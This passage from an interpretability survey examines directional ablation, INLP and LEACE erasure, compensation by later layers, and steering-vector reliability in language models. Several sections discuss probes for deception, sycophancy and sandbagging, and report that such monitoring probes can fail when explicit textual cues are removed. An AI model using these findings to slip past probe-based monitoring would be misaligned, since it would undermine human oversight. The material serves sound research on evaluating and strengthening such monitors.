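Jiang applied the refit check to small four-layer models trained on three tasks that require keeping track of a running state. Two are the parity and bracket tasks described earlier. In the third, called S₃, the model receives a sequence of reorderings of three objects and must give their combined result, which has six possible values. The models were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that updates a hidden state as it reads), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each model four times per task, for 60 runs in all.

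In each run he fitted a probe for the correct answer, deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe. On the bracket task, accuracy at the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the deletion. On parity, accuracy at Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. The two exceptions were both Mamba runs on parity, and the difference was substantial in only one of them.

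Jiang explains the result with a two-coordinate example. A network writes a yes-or-no answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablating that direction leaves (0, y), so the answer is still there and a new probe can read it perfectly. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second.

This is also an example of the cosine problem. The written direction is (1, 1)/√2, and its cosine with the probe's direction is 0.71. Ablating the probe's direction removes half the contrast, and because there is no noise, the remaining half is enough to distinguish the feature's values. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 would delete both copies. Two linear copies of a feature in the same activation therefore amount to a single written direction that only partly aligns with the probe's.

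Jiang concludes that ablating a single direction can't test whether a model needs a feature. His experiments support this for directions taken from probe weights. For a yes-or-no property such as parity, the equal-means theorem implies that ablating one direction is enough to make a refitted logistic probe fail, if that direction is the exact difference between the two class means.

### Erasing a subspace instead

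To remove more, Jiang used INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which deletes one probe direction after another. He stopped when no linear probe beat chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. He then ran the model with all those directions deleted and, as a control, with the same number of random directions deleted.

The table gives averages over four runs, with each loss given as a share of the accuracy above chance. Chance accuracy is 0.50 for parity, 0.17 for S₃ and 0.09 for brackets.

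| Task and model | Directions deleted | Refitted probe accuracy | Loss from INLP | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| S₃, Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
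| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Brackets, LSTM | 100 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

On parity and S₃, deleting a single probe direction lowered performance by 0 to 4.9 percent. Deleting the whole INLP subspace lowered it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and model.

These tasks make a good test because we know the right answer. In nearly all the parity and S₃ runs, Jiang ablated directions at the model's last layer, which is followed only by the output head and any final normalisation. The model outputs the same quantity that the probe decodes, so the last activation has to contain it, and no later layer could have recomputed it. The near-zero effects of ablating single directions were therefore false negatives caused by incomplete removal. The large losses from INLP are expected for the same reason, so they show that the method can detect a dependence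 that must exist, but little about how the models work.

In one Mamba run on parity, by contrast, INLP deleted 23 directions and a new probe scored 0.514, but the model's accuracy didn't change. Since this was also the last layer, parity must have survived in a form that the output head could use but the probe couldn't detect. Normalisation could explain this. In the earlier example, the two classes had equal means. If every activation also has a second coordinate of 1 and is then scaled to length 1, the first class stays at 0 along the first coordinate, while the second class moves to −0.95 or 0.71 and now averages 0.29. A linear output head could use that difference, although a probe trained before normalisation would have found none.

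### How far the results can be trusted

Many of these erasures are incomplete by Jiang's own standard. After 100 deletions, a newly trained probe could still recover parity from the LSTM with 86 percent accuracy, yet the model had lost 97 percent of its accuracy above chance. The output head is fixed, so it can fail even when a new probe can still recover the information.

On brackets, deleting 100 random directions is destructive by itself, so deleting 32 gives a much clearer comparison. With 32 deletions, INLP reduced the transformer's performance by 83 percent, compared with 4 percent for random deletion. Random deletion still reduced the LSTM's performance by 28 percent.

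Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Deleting up to 256 of their 768 dimensions removed 71 and 89 percent of their above-chance accuracy on parity, respectively, compared with 2 and 1 percent for random deletion. But across both tasks, the accuracy of new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia on parity and 40 points for the small Mamba model.

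The figures for single directions are inconsistent. An appendix reports drops on parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, far above the stated maximum of 4.9 percent. If the higher figures are right, the contrast with INLP remains but is smaller. The study has a single author, and the discrepancy is a reason to replicate it.

Some of its null results have simpler causes. In the pretrained Mamba model, activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting that direction hardly changed any activation. Jiang attributes this to standardisation, because converting the probe's weights back to raw coordinates emphasises coordinates that barely vary. He interprets a single-direction result only if the direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

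Ablating only at the layer where the probe is most accurate can also produce a null, because the effect may be much larger at another layer. In the same Mamba model, the bracket probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99 percent, but ablating its direction there reduced performance by less than 1 percent. Ablating four layers earlier reduced it by 46 percent. Pythia showed the same pattern, with the largest drop in performance four layers before the layer where its probe was most accurate.

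### Can the model use what a new probe can read?

A refitted probe may be too strict a test. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that the aim is to explain an existing model, so what matters is whether its current layers can still use the property, not whether a retrained model could learn to use what remains.

Canby and colleagues trained validation probes on unmodified activations, using separate data, and left them fixed. BERT had to choose between singular and plural verbs, and the interventions changed how it represented the subject's grammatical number. They call an intervention complete if the validation probe for the subject's number gives the intended output. For removal, this means assigning equal probability to singular and plural. They call it selective if the probe for another property, the number of a nearby noun,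 gives the same output as before the intervention.

Removal methods, including INLP, were less complete at every layer than methods that rewrite singular as plural. No method was reliable at all layers, and interventions tended to become less selective as they became more complete. The more complete and reliable interventions also changed BERT's behaviour more, as we would expect if incomplete removal causes some of the small effects in this literature.

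A fixed probe can fail to detect a feature that the model still uses, because the model's layers may read it along another direction. If a refitted probe also fails, that is stronger evidence that the feature was removed, but if it succeeds, we still don't know whether the model can use the information it found.

### Amnesic probing and the cost of larger erasures

Jiang's test builds on *Amnesic Probing*, which also used INLP and had two controls. The information control compares the drop in performance with the drop from random deletions of the same size. The selectivity control gives the correct labels back to the model. If performance recovers, the drop was probably due to the missing property. If it doesn't, the erasure destroyed something else.

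The main objection to a larger erasure is that it removes more off-target content. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gives some weight to off-target features even in a setting designed to favour the right ones. Each round of INLP can therefore delete some of those features, and the damage accumulates.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* measured this in BERT. For grammatical relations, which have 41 classes, INLP made 779 projections in a 768-dimensional space. Mean Projection, which deletes one difference in means per class, and LEACE needed at most 41. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1 percent before any deletion.

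| Property removed | INLP | Random, same number | Mean Projection | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP fails the information control in the first two rows, but the control is unusually harsh there. Jointly deleting 779 random directions would almost certainly delete the entire activation, while INLP's directions probably overlap and so delete less. The selectivity control is more informative. When the model was given the correct labels for grammatical relations again, its accuracy was 87 percent after INLP and about 97 percent after either of the other methods, so INLP had destroyed more information that the labels couldn't replace.

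Belrose and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. INLP deleted 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11. A researcher using INLP would conclude that BERT relies on parts of speech mainly in its middle layers, but the effect at those layers is close to null with LEACE, even though linear probes read parts of speech best in the earlier layers.

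They also erased parts of speech at every layer of larger models, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier erasures had changed. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, another method that equalises the means but makes larger edits, raised it to 3.24. Since both methods meet the same standard of removal, the difference must come from off-target damage.

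Even LEACE's effect may include some damage beyond that of removing part-of-speech information. In Pythia-6.9B the loss rose to 3.57, while a predictor using only word frequencies would get 2.66. Removing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context.

### Compensation by later layers

Another possible reason that complete erasures in BERT's early layers had almost no effect is that later layers recovered the property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that in the *Amnesic Probing* experiments, probes could often read a property at a later layer after INLP had removed it from an earlier one. The later layers may have turned a nonlinear trace of the property back into a linear one, or copied the property from other tokens.

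Most of the evidence on compensation comes from ablating whole components of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random, so it might be expected to teach the network to work without them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads and on ordinary text, but the repair was imperfect and noisy.

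Other components can compensate for an ablation so well that it appears to have no effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads normally write the correct name, which then scores an average of 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Deleting all three changed that lead by 0.28, or 11 percent, because eight backup heads compensated. Deleting the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

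Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after deleting the main heads. They rank heads by how much the effect grows from the first ablation to the second. They prove that no score based on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

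They also confirmed the explanation by freezing the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their original values, then deleting the main heads, which made the lead fall sharply. One could run the same test after a directional ablation. If freezing later components turns a null effect into a large one, the model was using the feature and those components were compensating for its loss.

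### Is the compensation there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components always counteract an earlier signal, and that deleting the signal only stops them from doing so, without switching anything on. They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer.

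They varied the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, which is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the difference between true and false statements is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution E of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with negative γ opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because the team chose components that promote or suppress words about truth. At values of λ left out of the fit, the fitted lines had a median error of 9 percent of each component's range, but they held only for λ between −1 and 1.

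This is compatible with dormant backups. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing when λ is 1, so it looks irrelevant in the intact model. Its contribution grows steadily as the signal weakens, with no sudden switch.

The effect of an inexact ablation depends on how compensation varies with the amount of signal removed. If every response is linear, compensation reduces the effect by the same proportion at every cosine. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output and counterweights subtract 0.6. Exact ablation then lowers the output by 0.4, and ablation at a cosine of 0.7 lowers it by about half as much. But if a backup starts only when the signal is nearly gone, ablating a poor estimate of the direction might lower the output, while ablating a better estimate would activate the backup and have no effect.

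Ordinary processing can also cancel a feature soon after it appears. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction. The paper suggests that layers add candidate features, some of which the next layer removes.

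If so, a probe could detect a feature at one layer just before the next layer removes it. Ablating the feature there would have little effect because the model makes little use of it, so a null result would be correct. But the cosines describe everything a layer adds, and they don't show that any particular feature is removed this way. The pattern was also absent from GPT-2, the model used in much of the work on compensation.

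### Deleting the direction at every layer

Ablating v at every layer, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* does, stops the model from writing along v, but the model may still write the feature along u. If a later layer restores a contrast of 1 along u, deleting v again leaves s² of it, which is 19 percent at a cosine of 0.9 and 75 percent at 0.5. The deletion doesn't affect a backup that writes along a direction perpendicular to v.

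Random-direction controls don't correct for compensation either, because compensation depends on what is deleted. Gong and colleagues deleted 16 other sets of three heads, each chosen to do about as much damage as deleting the main heads, and this didn't reveal the known backups (average AUC 0.40). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found, in an image model, that compensation depended on the content of the deleted block and not on the size of the disturbance. Ablating a feature may therefore trigger compensation that ablating a random direction doesn't, so the two can have equally small effects even though the model uses only the feature.

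## What do papers report about the quality of a direction, and what would a reader need?

Recent papers offer three kinds of evidence that a direction is good: different estimation methods agree on it, individual examples point the same way, or it classifies and steers well. None of these measures the cosine with the feature's true direction, and all three can be strong even when the direction represents a confound. To interpret an ablation, a reader needs a cosine with a stated reference, along with several numbers that a cosine doesn't provide.

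### Agreement between estimation methods

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference in means with the weights of a logistic regression probe at each layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. The table gives the average cosine over layers. Its last column applies the c² rule to that average to estimate how much ablating one direction would reduce a contrast along the other.

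| Feature and model | Average cosine | Contrast removed |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion, Llama | 0.99 | 98% |
| Compassion, Qwen | 0.98 | 96% |
| Honesty, Llama | 0.94 | 88% |
| Honesty, Qwen | 0.80 | 64% |

The paper attributes the low value for honesty in Qwen to overlap between the two groups of activations, which makes the classifier rotate its boundary to separate them better. It suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. That is reasonable for classification, but the difference in means may be better for ablation because it estimates the written direction.

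Even a cosine of 0.99 between two methods' directions shows only that the methods extract nearly the same thing from the same examples, and that thing could be a confound. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because the methods may converge to different directions or one may be noisier, as Said and colleagues found for probe weights.

A trained probe's direction also depends on its training settings. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the groups are separable, the probe moves towards the direction with the widest margin as its penalty shrinks. The paper therefore replaces trained probes with a family of directions that has an exact formula, built from the difference in means and the best readout Σ⁻¹d. It tests each unit vector as both a probe and a steering vector.

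Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five probes each for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two probes were differences in means and three came from logistic regression. Some used the last token, some averaged over tokens, and one learned which tokens to weight. For each behaviour, a heat map shows the cosine between every pair of probe directions at one layer.

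Bajwa and Poesio interpret cosines well below 1 as evidence that the directions differ, but ruling out noise would require a split-half figure for each probe. They also computed the cosines at layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy, but steered both behaviours at layers 6 to 10, with new directions fitted at each layer. The heat maps for those two behaviours therefore describe directions that were not used for steering.

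### Accuracy and steering success

Bajwa and Poesio also show that a high classification score is weak evidence about a direction's effect. The table gives the AUC on held-out examples and the steering effect for three of their directions. They measured the effect by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. A value of 1 means steering moved the answer by as much as it usually differs between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

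| Behaviour | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Regression with learned token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000; 0.30 | 1.000; −0.01 | 1.000; 0.20 |
| High stakes | 0.962; 1.54 | 0.993; 0.95 | 0.996; 1.30 |
| Sycophancy | 0.928; −0.53 | 0.970; 0.03 | 0.974; 0.36 |

All three deception directions classified perfectly, but steering with one of them had almost no effect. Part of the reason may be the size of the steering step. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that one step would move the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. Only the difference in means can do this completely, and a step along any other direction presumably matches the averages only along that direction. If the direction's cosine with the difference in means is c, the step is c times as long as the difference in means and covers c² of the gap, or 9 percent at a cosine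 of 0.3. Without the cosine at the steered layers, we can't tell whether the direction has little effect on the model or the step was too small.

Steering success also depends on how it is measured. On real conversations, steering twice as far along the difference in means for high stakes moved the model's yes-or-no judgement by 1.34. But when the model wrote its own replies, another model's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

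A probe's ability to classify can also depend on explicit cues in the text. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes then usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a similar weakness in probes on models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For these models, the AUC for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

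### Consistency between examples

A steering vector is often the average of many activation differences, one for each pair of examples. Directional agreement is the average cosine between those differences and the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether directional agreement predicts steering success in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, with 250 pairs for training and 500 questions for testing.

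Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher directional agreement, and it pushed fewer of their answers the wrong way. Overall, about a third of answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. The correlation between directional agreement and steering success ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across models.

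Directional agreement is therefore a useful forecast of steering. Its connection to the quality of v is looser. Suppose that every difference equals the same vector plus independent noise, and that a single difference typically has a cosine of m with that vector. The average of n differences then has a squared cosine of about

c² ≈ nm² / (1 + (n − 1)m²),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula for n parts. With m = 0.2 and n = 250, c² is 0.91. The individual differences barely agree with the average, yet the average is close to its limit. Low agreement mostly shows that examples vary a lot in other ways, or that no single direction suits them all.

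A confound can produce high directional agreement. Braun and colleagues recorded activations at the answer token, such as "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" always matched the behaviour, every difference would contain the contrast between the two words. Directional agreement would then be high, and adding the vector would make "Yes" more likely, which would count as success. Varying which answer matches the behaviour would largely cancel this contrast in the average.

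The length of the vector may also explain some of the correlation with effect size, because a longer vector pushes activations further. Braun and colleagues added the average difference without scaling it to length 1, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports longer activation differences in the datasets that were easier to steer. Length wouldn't explain why fewer answers moved the wrong way, since to first order the sign of an effect doesn't depend on the vector's length.

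Bhattarai and Alhanai compared these measures with a known true direction in artificial activations. The cosine with the true direction had a rank correlation of 0.90 with directional agreement and 0.91 with a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups, so the sampling formula for a difference in means predicts the result. But their noise came from the same distribution in both groups, so the test could not include confounds. They also caution that an unknown third factor could cause both good recovery and good steering in real models.

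The kind of prompt used to estimate a direction can change it, even when repeated estimates from each kind agree closely. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated estimates from one kind of prompt had cosines above 0.99. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, although all seven kinds steered about equally well on average. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.07, ablating one would remove only 0.5 percent of a contrast along the other.

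Some stability figures are also inflated because the vectors being compared share data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors from random subsets with a vector from all 500 pairs, and finds cosines above 0.95 at 150 pairs for most datasets. Because the 150 pairs are part of the 500, the expected cosine would be about √(150/500), or 0.55, even if the differences were pure noise. Comparing vectors computed from separate halves of the data avoids this overlap.

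### A necessity check for safety probes

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes testing a monitoring direction by ablation as well as by classification and steering. The author studied refusal and sycophancy in four model families, with directions from differences in means and logistic regression. In Gemma-2, the difference in means could detect refusal and steer it, but ablating it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The proposed check has four steps:

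1. Compute the difference in means, then compute it again after deleting the direction along which activations vary most within the groups.
2. Take the cosine between the two results. If it is at least 0.80, keep the original direction, and otherwise use the second one.
3. Ablate the chosen direction at every token and calculate a 95 percent interval for the change in the behaviour's rate.
4. Accept the direction if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

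The diagnostic cosine for refusal was 0.54 in Gemma-2, 0.12 in Mistral, and at least 0.92 in Llama-3. For sycophancy in Llama-3, it was 1.00. Switching to the second direction for refusal in Gemma-2 changed the 3-point rise to a 17-point fall.

This cosine isn't a cosine with the true direction. Let p be the unit vector along which activations vary most within the groups, and let v be the original difference in means, scaled to length 1. Deleting p from v leaves a vector whose cosine with v is

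√(1 − (v·p)²).

The diagnostic therefore measures only how far v overlaps p. A value of 0.80 means that v has a cosine of 0.6 with p, and 0.12 means that they are nearly parallel. The author interprets a large overlap as a confound, but a genuine feature can also vary a lot within a group, for example when some refusals are much firmer than others. The author also calls a direction with a diagnostic cosine of 1 "confound-free", although a confound that varies little within the groups would also give a value of 1.

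The author applied the check to 22 test cells and reports that it recovered all 17 directions that had a causal effect and correctly raised an alarm in the other 5. These labels don't appear to be independent of the check. The post identifies a causal direction by whether ablating it changes the behaviour, and the last two steps of the check measure exactly that, so the two agree almost automatically. The 22 cells do test the choice between the original and second directions, but the author set the threshold for that choice on the same data. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices.

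Some of the cells must also be repeated measurements, perhaps at different stages of training, since four families, two features and two methods give at most 16 combinations. A stronger test would fix the threshold in advance and apply it to new models in which researchers had planted a behaviour along a known direction.

The check ablates only one direction, but the post interprets an alarm as evidence that no linear direction at that layer silences the feature. Another direction might still work. In the post's results for sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the difference in means had a clear effect, while ablating the logistic regression direction did not. Small samples could also cause an alarm. With 50 responses in each condition and a behaviour rate near one half, the interval extends about 19 points either way, so a fall as large as Gemma-2's could go undetected. The four steps include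 no random-direction control or refitted probe, although the post mentions that later layers could restore a deleted signal.

### Five ablation studies

Five ablation studies from 2025 and 2026 report these checks unevenly. They are this post, *From Behavior to Mechanism*, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Jiang's study of refitted probes, and *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025). The five were chosen for convenience and can't represent the field.

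Three of the five studies clearly report a cosine between estimated directions, one clearly reports a split-half or sample-size figure for the direction, and one clearly reports a refitted probe. None clearly reports all three. These counts include only unmistakable cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

The reported cosines also measure different things. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compares directions from separate halves of the data, and the LessWrong post compares two versions of the same estimate. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares directions for three reasons to withhold an answer: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. The directions for the last two reasons had relatively high cosines with each other in the middle layers, where interventions worked best. This suggests that the two directions share a component,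 but the cosines don't measure how accurate any of the three directions is.

The other two studies have strong controls of another kind. Jiang compared a probe direction with 500 random ones, enough to detect effects that chance would produce about once in 500 draws. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* used random directions and directions estimated from shuffled labels. Its main ablation lowered a classification score for one text-embedding model from 0.712 to 0.673, averaged over 20 splits of the data. Averaging makes the score more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the directions from the 20 splits agreed with each other.

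### Why no single cutoff works

A rule such as "the cosine must exceed 0.8" would be too strict for some claims and far too lenient for others. The formulas and invented examples from earlier sections give these requirements:

| Claim | Cosine needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is related to the reference | About 0.05 | Three times the chance value in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance |
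| Ablation pushes a behaviour's probability below one half | 0.41 to 0.87 | The threshold example, with the feature's strength between 3 and 10 |
| Ablation removes 90 percent of the contrast | 0.95 | Groups that differ only in the feature |
| The new off-target contrast is below 10 percent of the original | 0.995 | Groups that differ only in the feature |
| The on-target effect must exceed the off-target effect | 0.995 | An output gradient with a cosine of 0.1 with u |
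| A refitted probe is at most 60 percent accurate | 0.992 to 0.9997 | The refitted-probe example, with σ_w between 1 and 0.2 |

The ordinary cosine is the wrong measure for some claims. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measures how well a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness works on another. The ordinary cosine between probe directions explained 56 percent of the variation in AUC, and as little as 1 percent under some conditions. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98 percent.

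The weighted cosine does so well because it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes can give nearly the same scores even if their weights differ greatly in coordinates that hardly vary. However, what an ablation removes still depends on the ordinary cosine.

### An example report

To apply the c² rule, a reader needs a reference direction, with both vectors in the coordinates used for the ablation. A paper should report c and c² with intervals, along with a chance level that reflects how activations vary. The reader also needs results from separate on-target and off-target ablations to interpret a change in behaviour, and from a refitted probe to tell whether the feature is still readable.

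The following invented report describes ablating a sentiment direction in a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The behavioural measure is the mean log-odds of the label "positive" on positive reviews minus the mean on negative reviews. This gap is 6.0 before ablation.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate v | Difference in means from 200 positive and 200 negative reviews; raw activations at layer 16, last token |
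| Reference u | Difference in means from 500 other pairs, matched for topic and length; same layer, token and coordinates |
| Split-half agreement | 0.85 for v, 0.96 for u |
| Cosine c | 0.80 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.84) |
| Share removed, c² | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.71) |
| Chance level | 95% of shuffled-label estimates have an absolute cosine with u below 0.15 |
| Contrast along u, new matched pairs | 10.0 before ablating v, 3.6 after |
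| Refitted probe, new matched pairs | 97% accurate before ablation, 87% after ablating v, 60% after ablating u |
| Fall in the log-odds gap | 3.4 for v, 4.0 for u |
| Fall from each part of the v ablation | 2.6 on-target, 0.9 off-target |
| Fall from 100 random directions, matched for size of deletion | 0.1 on average, 0.4 at most |

The reference defines sentiment as whatever differs between the matched pairs. The reference is probably cleaner than v because topic and length cancel, but it could still include another difference, such as politeness.

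The split-half agreements imply, by the Spearman–Brown formula, that v has a cosine of 0.96 with its limit and u has a cosine of 0.99 with its own. If the limits were identical, we would expect c to be about 0.95. The observed 0.80 implies that the limits have a cosine of about 0.84. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would therefore barely improve v, but matching the reviews for topic and length might help.

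Ablating v should remove 58 to 71 percent of a contrast along u, if u is treated as exact. But u has sampling error. In the worst case, the share removed along the direction u would converge to with unlimited data could be anywhere between 50 and 77 percent, even if c were exactly 0.80.

A cosine of 0.80 is far above anything that shuffled labels produce, so the estimate is not meaningless, but it could still be confounded.

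The c² rule predicts that 3.6 of the original contrast of 10.0 will remain, which matches the measurement. A much larger or smaller remainder would suggest that the new pairs also differ along w.

Sentiment can still be decoded easily with a refitted probe after ablating v, so unchanged behaviour would have been weak evidence that the model doesn't use sentiment. The probe's 60 percent after ablating u suggests that even this reference direction misses a little of the feature.

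The on-target and off-target effects on behaviour add up to 3.5, close to the 3.4 for the whole ablation, so the first-order formula works well here. About a quarter of the effect is off-target. This off-target part is more than twice the largest random effect, which suggests that w contains something specific that the model uses, perhaps length.

Dividing the whole effect by c² would give 5.3, well above the 4.0 from ablating u, because it would count the off-target effect as part of sentiment. Dividing only the on-target effect by c² gives 4.1. Ablating u still leaves a gap of 2.0 between positive and negative reviews, which could come from other features, compensation by later layers, or the part of sentiment that u doesn't capture.
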